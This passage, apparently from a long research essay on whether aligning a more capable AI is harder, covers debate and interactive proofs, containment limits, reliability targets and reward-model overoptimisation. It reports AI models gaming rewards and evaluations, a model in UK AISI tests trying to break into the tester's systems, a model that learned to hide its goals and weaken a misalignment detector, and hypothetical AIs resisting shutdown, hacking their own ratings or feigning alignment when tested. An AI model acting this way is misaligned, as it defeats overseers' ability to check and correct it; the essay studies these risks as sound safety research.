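Even a perfect tiling theorem would leave out much of alignment, because tiling can preserve whatever goals an AI already has, good or bad. An AI with the goal of turning the world into paperclips could completely trust an exact copy of itself. This work is also far from applying to real systems. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as an open question how such requirements would persist when language models repeatedly revise their own improvement process.

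Löb's theorem sometimes helps a program predict its equal. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers programs that read each other's code and then choose whether to cooperate. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When DupocBot plays against its own copy, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that both searches succeed if the programs have enough time, even though each program's choice depends on the other's. Both then cooperate, and each has correctly predicted its equal without simulating it. But each predicts only one move, by a program whose code it can read, and an aligner needs to know much more than that.

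### Catching a stronger liar

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover that may have any amount of it, and that may be lying. Suppose a prover claims that two networks, A and B, are different. Each consists of a thousand numbered points with lines between some of them, and "different" means that no renumbering of the points turns A into B. The verifier can't try every renumbering, because the number of them has 2,568 digits. It does this instead:

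1. It tosses a coin in secret to choose A or B.
2. It renumbers the points of the chosen network at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. It asks the prover which network this was.

If A and B really are different, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are the same network with different numbering, the scrambled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess. The chance that a lying prover gets through k rounds is

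(1/2)^k

This is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and less than one in a million after twenty. The prover's capability does not appear in the formula. A superintelligence would do no better than a child, because the message contains no information about the coin toss. (The prover must not see the coin. One that could hack the verifier's computer would pass every round.)

This works for a wide range of problems. Adi Shamir proved that a verifier running in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long.

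*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out that the classical results start from an exact mathematical description of the computation. Whether every passage of a contract is right depends on human judgement, which nobody can describe mathematically. Theorists treat human judgement as an oracle, a box that answers questions without revealing how it works, and Shamir's result does not carry over to computations that consult an oracle.

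### Using one AI against another

Adding a second prover solves that problem in theory. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each can attack the weakest part of the other's case, then of the reply, until they disagree about something simple enough for the judge to decide. With perfect play, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, where a correct "yes" comes with a proof that is quick to check.

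Real AIs can't debate perfectly. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that its opponent can detect that there is a mistake but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has come up in experiments.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid this problem by making the debaters write out their whole argument. In one version, the verifier accepts a true claim with a probability of at least 3/5 and a false one with a probability of at most 2/5. That error rate is high for a single debate, but a majority vote over 101 independent debates would cut it to about 2%. The greater drawback is that the debaters must spell out every step, even for an enormous computer program.

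*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the AIs can skip most of the steps. One AI, Alice, divides her claim into smaller claims, and another, Bob, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to point out an estimate that is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give many of her claims low probabilities and she can't show that he is wrong. Bob needs about as much computation as Alice, so this protection depends on the two AIs being roughly equal.

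The method also requires a stable argument, meaning one that small errors in the parts can't overturn. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate this with a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she is lying about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those on her list. Bob picks one from the list at random and has at least a 1/4 chance of catching a lie. After k picks, the chance that Alice has escaped is at most

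(3/4)^k

or 5.6% after ten picks and less than 1% after seventeen. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single lie could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. In Li and colleagues' protocol he can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she then loses, even if she was right.

Checking a paper may itself require a debate, which makes Bob's job harder. With three levels of claims like Alice's, each attempt has at least a 1/64 chance of reaching a lie, so he needs about 300 attempts to be 99% sure of catching one. That is still far less work than checking everything, since 99 claims at each level make 970,299 at the bottom. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only as an oracle.

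Chen and colleagues doubt that debate's assumptions are realistic, because it needs two equally capable AIs, one of them truthful. (Similar models may also make the same errors, and so fail to expose them.) They show that one prover is enough if the final answer would stay the same when a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong, since the verifier can then check a sample. No single-prover method works for every computation that uses an oracle.

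### Whether alignment is that kind of problem

To use any of these methods on alignment, someone has to define the property to be checked and break it down into steps that the verifier can judge. Both can be done for the claim that two networks are different, but nobody has yet done either for the claim that an AI will never turn against us.

Even with excellent checking, it is still difficult to define the property to check. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built small, proven-correct programs that check the work of much larger ones. The larger program has to supply evidence for each answer, so an agent can't exploit a bug in that program to get a wrong answer accepted. The specification, which states what the software is supposed to do, is the weaker part, and the paper recommends that humans concentrate on it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems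 that do science, notes that a formal proof checker can't be gamed but is useful only once there is a formal statement to prove.

Proofs about neural networks are hard even when the statement to be proved is clear. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross says that the biggest obstacles involve randomness. A network can contain a lot of small noise that roughly cancels out, but a proof still has to account for it.

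A superintelligent aligner might be much better than humans at writing both definitions and proofs. But checking an AI's answers would still differ from checking its goals. A debate can show that a particular plan is safe, but the AI that proposed it may have behaved well only because it expected a debate.

### Programs that nobody can judge

Some properties are easy to define but impossible to check in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to every property of what a program computes, except those that all programs have or all lack.

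Alfonseca et al. (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, argue that no procedure can always recognise harmful programs. For any harmless program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if Q stops, so a procedure that could always recognise harmful programs could also tell whether any Q stops. Turing showed that no procedure can do this. They conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle, assuming that it will include every program that a universal computer can run.

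The limit applies to aligners at every level of capability and has little to do with how powerful the target is. A ten-line program could search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and delete all your files if it found one. To show the program is safe, you would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that designers don't have to judge arbitrary programs, because they can choose to build one they understand. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. An AI also doesn't need to be able to run arbitrary programs to surpass humans at everything they do.

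This reply seems right as an answer to the impossibility claim. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which argues that programs can evade every limited verification scheme, also accepts that this result doesn't make any particular system unsafe. But the reply is about people who write their own programs. Developers of a neural network choose the data and the training method, and then have to find out what they made. Many current AI agents also write and run their own code.

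An AI that could anticipate its checker would raise a more practical version of the problem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers an automatic gate that must decide whether each proposed update to an AI is an improvement. It constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. So no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. Making the gate random or secret doesn't remove this limit, although a secret gate is harder to exploit. A gate that accepts only updates with a proof of improvement never accepts a bad one, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

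The trick fails if the gate scores only what an update can do within a fixed time. The gate takes longer than that to run, so an update that tried to run it would time out. The gate is safe from this attack because it uses more computation than the update can. But a time limit can also let the score rise while the program loses abilities. Suppose a program can do ten tasks, all too slowly to count, and each update makes one task fast while breaking another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks it can do has fallen from 10 to 5.

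### What changes when both become more capable

Rice's theorem supports neither the gap view nor the power view. It applies both to a student checking a short program and to a superintelligence checking its peer, and the limit it places on verification doesn't become stricter as the program becomes more powerful.

The tiling results concern a gap, but the gap is between axioms. A system can't prove that its equal is trustworthy, but it can prove this about a system with a suitably weaker theory, and this remains true as both theories get stronger. The gap view predicts this pattern. The results are not very encouraging for two superintelligences, because equality is never enough for this kind of proof.

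Interactive proofs make the capability gap matter less, since they let a weak verifier check a much stronger prover on problems that someone can define. In prover-estimator debate, the important gap is between the two debaters. Humans can't play the estimator against a superintelligence, but another superintelligence could, which is an advantage of having an equal as the aligner.

An AI's absolute level of capability can still matter because it can affect how much there is to check. Suppose the target becomes ten times larger and the aligner ten times faster. If the work of checking grows in proportion to the target's size, it takes as long as before, as the gap view predicts. If the work grows with the square of the size, it takes ten times as long, which fits the power view. If the work hardly grows at all, as in the most efficient interactive proofs, it takes less time. Testing every possible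 input would be hopeless, because each extra bit of input doubles the number of cases, and a tenfold faster aligner could cover only about three more bits. Nobody has defined the task of checking whether a mind has the right goals precisely enough to count the steps, so nobody can yet work out which of these cases applies.

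## How reliable a more powerful system must be

Checking an AI could become cheaper and still not be enough, if a more powerful AI also has to be more reliable. The power view's argument from stakes says that it does, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose a failure costs H, the system makes N consequential decisions a year, and people will accept an average loss of L a year. The highest acceptable chance of failure per decision is then

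r = L / (N × H)

An AI that approves refunds for a shop might make 1,000 decisions a year, each of which could lose $100. If the owner accepts an average loss of $100 a year, the acceptable failure rate per decision, r, is 100 / (1,000 × 100), or 1 in 1,000. A more capable AI that does the purchasing for a large manufacturer might make a million decisions a year, each of which could lose $100,000. If the acceptable loss is still $100 a year, r is 1 in a billion. The standard is a million times stricter because the number of decisions and the possible loss from each have both grown a thousandfold, and it is the same whoever aligns the AI.

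The acceptable loss probably wouldn't stay at $100. Supermarkets put up with far more theft than corner shops do. If L also grew a millionfold, to $100 million a year, r would still be 1 in 1,000. The argument from stakes is therefore weak for ordinary losses, which people can weigh against larger benefits. It is much stronger for losses nobody could recover from, because L can't keep growing once a single failure could destroy everything the benefits were for.

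The formula also assumes that each decision is a separate chance to fail. But an AI with the wrong goals might behave well a million times and fail only when failing would advance those goals. In that case N drops out of the formula, and the probability that the AI's goals are wrong must stay below L / H. In the example, this requirement becomes a thousand times stricter instead of a million times.

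### Safety targets in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators demand more reliability where the stakes are higher. Under US guidance, a system failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must occur less than once per million flight hours in a light plane with a single piston engine. For an airliner, the limit is once per billion hours, which is a thousand times stricter, although an airliner carries only perhaps fifty times as many people.

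The one-in-a-billion figure came from a calculation much like the one above. Regulators started from about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of these to failures of the aircraft's systems, and assumed about a hundred ways for such a failure to happen. Dividing the total among them gives one in a billion each. (If more powerful AI systems have new ways to fail, each way would likewise get a smaller share.)

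The US guideline for nuclear reactors is less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation, and less than one large early release of radiation in 100,000. The worldwide rate of severe core damage has been higher, at about one case in 2,900 years, based on five cases at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in the roughly 14,500 years that commercial reactors had run in total by 2011. Many of these reactors never had to meet the US guideline. But one tsunami caused three of the five failures, and a calculation that treats backup systems as independent can badly underestimate the risk of that kind of accident.

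### How much better the aligner must become

How hard it is to meet a standard a million times stricter depends on the method, and testing is an especially slow one. To be 95% sure that the chance of failure is below r, an aligner needs about 3/r tests in a row without a failure. That is 3,000 tests when r is 1 in 1,000, and 3 billion when r is 1 in a billion. Even an aligner that had become a thousand times faster would need a thousand times as long to meet the stricter standard. Three billion hours of test flights would take one aircraft about 342,000 years, and regulators don't require them. For software, they rely heavily on rules about how engineers develop and review it.

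High reliability takes much less effort to achieve with independent checks. If each check misses one failure in 1,000, two extra checks cut missed failures by a factor of a million. But if one failure in 10,000 gets past every check because all the checkers have the same blind spot, adding checks can never cut missed failures by more than a factor of 10,000.

A bigger lead over the target would help too. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If catching failures worked like winning games, making the odds a million times better would take another 2,400 points, roughly the difference between the world chess champion and a beginner. Nobody has shown that ratings predict such extreme odds. A peer has no lead, so its reliability would have to come from extra checks, helpers or time.

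### Situations that nobody can test safely

These calculations assume that the aligner can observe failures and fix them, which it can't do in the situations that matter most. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". The aligner has to train and test the AI on safe inputs, where it couldn't do catastrophic harm, and then rely on it to behave well on inputs that give it a real opportunity to do such harm. If the AI behaves badly on those inputs, the aligner may not get a second attempt.

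He doesn't think this alone makes the problem hopeless. Engineers have got some complex projects, including the Moon landing, right on the first attempt that mattered, and an AI has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually encounter. Success also provides some evidence that the method works and an AI that can help with the next attempt, although each new set of dangerous inputs is another first attempt.

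An equally capable aligner would remove some of the difficulty. It could judge complicated behaviour that humans can't, and might follow reasoning that they find incomprehensible. Other obstacles depend less on the capability gap. Nobody can observe how an AI behaves after a real cure for cancer until there is one, and a task that takes many months yields few training examples.

Carlsmith also expects safe inputs to become scarcer as the target AI becomes more capable, unless control over its options improves to match. A superintelligence very good at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at any length, and one very good at hacking might be dangerous to run on most computers.

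Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of situation, and a weak AI could do catastrophic harm in 10 of them. Its aligner can test it in the other 990. A much stronger AI could do such harm in 900, which leaves only 100 for testing. If a better aligner can contain the stronger AI securely in 800 of those 900, it can test 900 kinds of situation in total. That still leaves 100 untested, ten times as many as with the weak AI, and they probably include the worst ones.

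It is hard to say whether containment would keep up with capability. A superintelligent aligner should be harder to manipulate than a person and better at computer security. However, a test is informative only if the target can't tell it from real use. An AI that realises a bank is simulated may behave perfectly until it reaches a real one. The target has an advantage because it needs to notice only one mistake in the simulation, so the aligner has to get every detail right. If that advantage grows with capability, a superintelligence would find it harder to test another superintelligence than a human would to test another human.

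### Small errors under strong optimisation

The chance of failure and the harm from failure, treated separately so far, may be connected, because the same small error in an AI's goals can do more harm when the AI pursues them more effectively. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gave an early proof, using a model in which a human cares about several attributes of the world but the AI's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes eventually trade off against each other. One example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the community's well-being. The human's utility is the sum of all four, while the AI's goal counts only revenue and engagement quality.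 The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100.

Suppose that each attribute starts at 4 and none can fall below zero. The AI might then move the feed through these stages:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | AI's score | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 5.8 | 4 | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| Most resources diverted | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
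| AI's optimum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A weak optimiser that stopped at the second stage would have benefited the human. The last step raises the AI's score by only 0.14 but lowers the human's by almost 1.9.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimising any incomplete goal of this kind can make the human's utility arbitrarily low. The set of feasible states above any given level of utility must be compact, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Some attribute missing from the goal must also be able to fall far enough. The goal must stay fixed while the AI optimises it fully.

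Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem doesn't guarantee harm if the missing attributes can't fall very far. If every attribute in the feed had started at 3, for a total of 12, the human would have ended up better off, at 14.1. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, even though optimising an incomplete goal can plainly do damage in those cases too.

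The model also includes a remedy that supports the gap view. Each step can be an improvement if the AI doesn't waste resources and the human can update the AI's goal before the world has changed much. Updating it in time requires the human to be fast enough relative to the AI, so a faster aligner could manage a faster AI.

Later theory extends the worry to goals that leave out nothing humans value. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. An AI could agree with humans about three of them and still give the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. With twenty switches there are over a million settings, and one such error would still be enough to cause a crash. They also show that an AI can care about everything humans care about and still do badly because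 it trades those things off at different rates than humans do. Cross and colleagues establish only that some nearly correct goals are disastrous, and don't address how often training would produce them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable AI to make a fixed goal safe, if the goal rates only outcomes. In their simplest model, the answer is at least

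(1 / p) × K bits

Here p is the chance that any particular outcome is achievable, and K measures how much better than chance the AI must be at reaching safe outcomes. The 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be achievable and has to cover many possibilities.

If 1% of outcomes are safe, the AI must reach a safe one 99% of the time, and p is one in a million, then the minimum is about 6.5 million bits. This is less than a megabyte, a manageable amount. Marklund and colleagues get far larger numbers because they think that describing a single safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. Their conclusion depends on safe outcomes being that rare and on the AI generalising poorly from one outcome to another. They also find that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids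 catastrophe and can still produce something valuable.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model is an AI trained to predict which answers people prefer, and developers use its scores to train another model, called the policy. Here the policy is the system being aligned, and the reward model supplies the aligner's judgement. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised the policy against these imitations, and measured how the gold score changed.

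The gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from where they started. When the policy wrote n answers and the reward model picked the best, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

and when the policy learned by reinforcement, it followed

R = d(α − β log d)

The number α describes how fast the score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The first curve peaks at d = α / 2β, where the score is α² / 4β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2 with a gold score of 1, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking from about 22,000 answers brings d to 3 and the score down to 0.75. A better reward model with half the β would double the peak score. (The second curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1.)

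Larger reward models had a lower β, so stronger optimisation against them was safer. Making the policy larger had little effect, which is surprising because both the gap view and the power view would predict more trouble from a stronger target with the same aligner. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d and it exploited the reward model by about the same amount. However, Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, and they warned that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

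### What experiments in 2026 added

The same rise and fall appears in newer experiments with systems trained on written checklists instead of a single learned score. In a medical test from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the score used for training kept climbing to 72%.

The effect of policy size is still unclear. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited a weak checker at similar rates. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models cheated less, but a 32-billion-parameter model still had a cheating rate of 11.9% under the best conditions.

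An accurate judge isn't necessarily a good one to train on. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using the verdicts of AI judges. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight comparisons the policies reached a higher peak with judges that simply answered. With one reasoning judge, the policy's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. Larger judges often helped even when they were already bigger than the policy, so nothing special seems to happen when judge and policy are the same size. (A learned model supplied the final ratings here too, and the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained.)

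The result most favourable to the power view concerns the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Optimising beyond about log M therefore brings no further benefit and risks making things worse. A thousand comparisons support a K of about 7, and it takes a million to support 14. To double the usable optimisation, an aligner has to square the amount of feedback.

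They tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted far better than growth in proportion to M, though plain log M fitted almost as well in several tests. If stronger targets optimise harder, an aligner whose strength grows only in proportion to the target's will run short of feedback. The aligner could still stop optimising early, but the target would then be less useful rather than less safe.

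Regularly replacing the reward model helps, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, should improve the result by an amount proportional to log k. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that the gains from retraining shrink with each round.

### If the defenders are equally strong

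One objection to the argument from stakes is that H, the harm from a failure, depends on how capable others are. An AI that can break into any bank today could do enormous damage, but it might steal very little if every bank had an equally capable AI defending it. If everyone's capability rises together, H could stay about the same, and the system would need to be more reliable only because it makes more decisions.

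This seems plausible in some areas, perhaps including computer security, where a defender can search its own code for flaws before an attacker does. It is less plausible where attack is much easier than defence. Having smarter AIs to protect them doesn't make human bodies more resistant to engineered viruses, and a defender who needs months to vaccinate everyone can lose to an attacker who needs days.

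The defenders' failures also have to be independent. Suppose each of three defenders has a 10% chance of missing an attack. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it once in 1,000 attempts. If they are copies of one model with the same weakness, all three could miss it once in ten. If they are copies of the attacker, they might share its goals and help it.

H also has a ceiling, because a failure can at most destroy everything. Once a target could do that, making it more capable doesn't raise the stakes of a single failure. The argument from stakes therefore gives a strong reason to demand more reliability from a superintelligence than from a person, but a much weaker reason to demand more from it than from a less capable AI that could already end civilisation.

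### If the AI doesn't have to optimise the future

Carlsmith accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a roughly valueless world if it optimised for them hard enough. But he denies that developers need to build an AI whose goals would still produce a good world under that much optimisation, because they can instead aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Which actions the AI rejects then matters much more than its view of the ideal future.

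He thinks this allows far more error. Image classifiers make strange mistakes no human would make, but many are reliable enough to use. An AI's reasons for refusing to deceive people could be equally strange, as long as it refuses in the situations it actually meets. This is a good answer to the theorems about optimising a fixed goal to the extreme. Marklund and colleagues' result, for example, covers only goals that rate outcomes, which they contrast with goals that rate actions directly. They add that much of the promise of superintelligence comes from rewarding outcomes that humans don't know how to achieve, such as a cure for cancer, so developers may be reluctant to give up outcome-based goals.

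Carlsmith's hopes are mainly for AIs of intermediate capability, which could help align later ones. An AI that has some long-term goals as well as rules might look for a harmful plan that the rules don't forbid. It might also pretend to be aligned. Strange motives make its behavior in new situations harder to predict. If AIs are smarter than humans and have alien motives, he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them to turn down chances to take power.

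Limited goals also don't change the first calculation. Suppose an AI refuses a dangerous action 999,999 times out of a million. If it gets ten opportunities a year, it will take the action about once every 100,000 years. If greater power gives it a million opportunities a year, each with an independent chance of failure, it has a 63% chance of taking the action at least once that year.

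## Whether more power brings new kinds of failure

The last calculation treats a million opportunities as a million repeats of the same temptation, but a more powerful AI also gets opportunities that no weaker system had. For example, an AI that doesn't understand advanced biology can't misuse it, so its makers can't observe whether it would. This argument supports the power view if it still holds when the aligner's capability has grown as fast as the target's.

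### Small flaws and large options

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the argument with evolution. Natural selection favours people who leave more descendants, and it gave humans a desire for sex, which usually led to children. Then people invented contraception, which had not been available while that desire evolved, and used it to have sex without having children.

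Soares expects something similar with AI. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in video games to let certain characters remove it. The AI also answers moral questions well, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Later the AI's abilities extend far beyond its training, and it starts to resist being shut down. Soares thinks abilities extend further than good goals because an AI can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately from many different tasks, while nothing comparable moves its goals towards those of its makers.

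The evolutionary example is weaker evidence for the power view than it seems. Natural selection has no foresight, so the capability gap between this "aligner" and humans is extremely large. Soares himself accepts that humans, who can anticipate such problems, have a better chance than selection did.

The AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish builds on this argument in *To determine alignment difficulty, we need to know the absolute difficulty*. He worries that a much wider range of possible actions will amplify small differences in alignment. Take an AI assistant that cares mainly about being useful but also, very slightly, about its ratings. It values each option at

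usefulness + w × rating

where w is how much it cares about ratings. An honest answer has a usefulness of 10 and gets a rating of 8, while a flattering one has a usefulness of 7 and gets a 9. The assistant prefers the honest answer unless w is above 3, so an assistant with w = 0.01 behaves exactly like one with w = 0. Then it becomes capable enough to break into the ratings database and give itself a 2,000, which is of no use to anyone. With w = 0.01, it values the honest answer at 10.08 and the break-in at 20. To be safe, w now has to be below about 0.005, a standard 600 times stricter than before. (If the break-in could raise the rating only to 20, the limit would be about 0.83.)

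Ladish uses "relative" difficulty to mean how much further an AI's capabilities extend beyond its training than its alignment does, and "absolute" difficulty to mean how hard it is to make the alignment extend far enough at all. He thinks absolute difficulty matters more, because people need a well-aligned system before it becomes able to kill them easily. Both terms concern the AI being aligned, regardless of who the aligner is, so his distinction is different from the one between the power view and the gap view.

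Ladish suspects that the absolute difficulty of alignment is extremely high, but admits he has no strong argument for this. One commenter on his post suggests that an AI with good enough goals would use its growing abilities to protect those goals and correct its own weaknesses. Ladish agrees that people would then be in a very good position. In that case, more power would make alignment more secure, and the dispute is about how hard it is to give the AI good enough goals.

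### More failures or different ones

A more powerful system could fail more often in familiar ways, or it could fail in new ways. Suppose a bank's AI gets one transfer in 10,000 wrong. If it goes from 10,000 transfers a day to a million, its mistakes rise from one a day to a hundred. They are still the same kind of mistake, so the same checks catch them, and an aligner that has become a hundred times faster can deal with them in the same time as before.

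With a new kind of failure, the bank might see mistakes fall almost to zero before the AI persuades a junior employee to approve a transfer that the rules forbid. The earlier error rate wouldn't have predicted this, and checks on the amounts wouldn't catch it. Apart from the stricter standard that greater harm requires, only new kinds of failure threaten an aligner that has kept pace with its target. Developers could look for them by sorting one model's failures into categories and counting how many of the next model's failures fit none of them.

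Counting failures without sorting them by kind can hide a change in kind. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The tests asked models to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set rules. AISI ran five models 475 times each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, as The Decoder reported in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026), and more capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less than less capable ones.

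During one test that a setup error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. That is far more serious than looking up an answer online, but both count as cheating. AISI warns that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because more capable models may cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect.

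### When behaviour changes abruptly

An older experiment shows what a new kind of failure can look like in a very simple system. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards, each close to the true goal but not identical. Under five of these rewards, larger agents did worse on the true goal, and under four of those five, their behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

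In one of the traffic simulations, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true goal was to keep journeys short, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller agents merged the cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents stopped the cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the highway traffic no longer had to make room, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

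The smaller agents could have stopped the cars too, but they hadn't learned that doing so would increase their reward. So a system can begin to use an option that was always physically available to it. Finer control had a similar effect. When Pan and colleagues let the agents adjust a car's acceleration in smaller steps, the reward stayed about the same but the true result got worse.

Nobody could have predicted the change by extending the trend from smaller agents. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent, but each detector did little better than guessing on at least one task. However, greater capability caused no such decline under four of the faulty rewards, and in Riverraid larger agents did better on the true goal because they flew more skilfully.

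The experiment can't separate the gap view from the power view, because the agents became more capable while the reward, which stood in for the aligner, stayed the same, so the gap and the agents' power increased together. A competent traffic engineer would probably have noticed the stationary cars within minutes.

New kinds of failure can also appear without much change in power. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025. Researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to hide its goals, though they had never trained it to deceive anyone. When they asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

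*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a forum post, comes closer to testing whether capability amplifies small flaws. The experimenters trained models to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm. The rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%, and the cheating spread more in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. This is what we would expect if Ladish's argument is right, but two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the tasks were artificial and similar in structure.

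### Whether errors become less consistent

Failures might also become more erratic as models improve. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same tasks again and again, usually at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

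Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. Hägele and colleagues call variance as a share of total error "error-incoherence".

The share of error that came from inconsistency rose when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size depended on the task. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

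That conclusion goes well beyond the measurements, because incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, with 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, and a larger one has an error of 0.10, with 0.04 from bias and 0.06 from variance. The larger model's incoherence is 60% instead of 25%, yet its answers vary less. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* raises this kind of objection and adds that in another model family, Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. A reply from the study's side agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially of superintelligence.

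If powerful systems did fail erratically, a peer would struggle to predict their failures, since knowing what a system can do doesn't help much in predicting noise. But noise is also easier to remove. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to a tenth, although this doesn't work for irreversible actions.

The tasks also had known targets, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the models' training goals were seriously wrong for those tasks. When the training goal is wrong, as it was for the stopped cars, the researchers expect bias to dominate as models improve, because the other sources of error shrink.

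### How much cheating depends on capability

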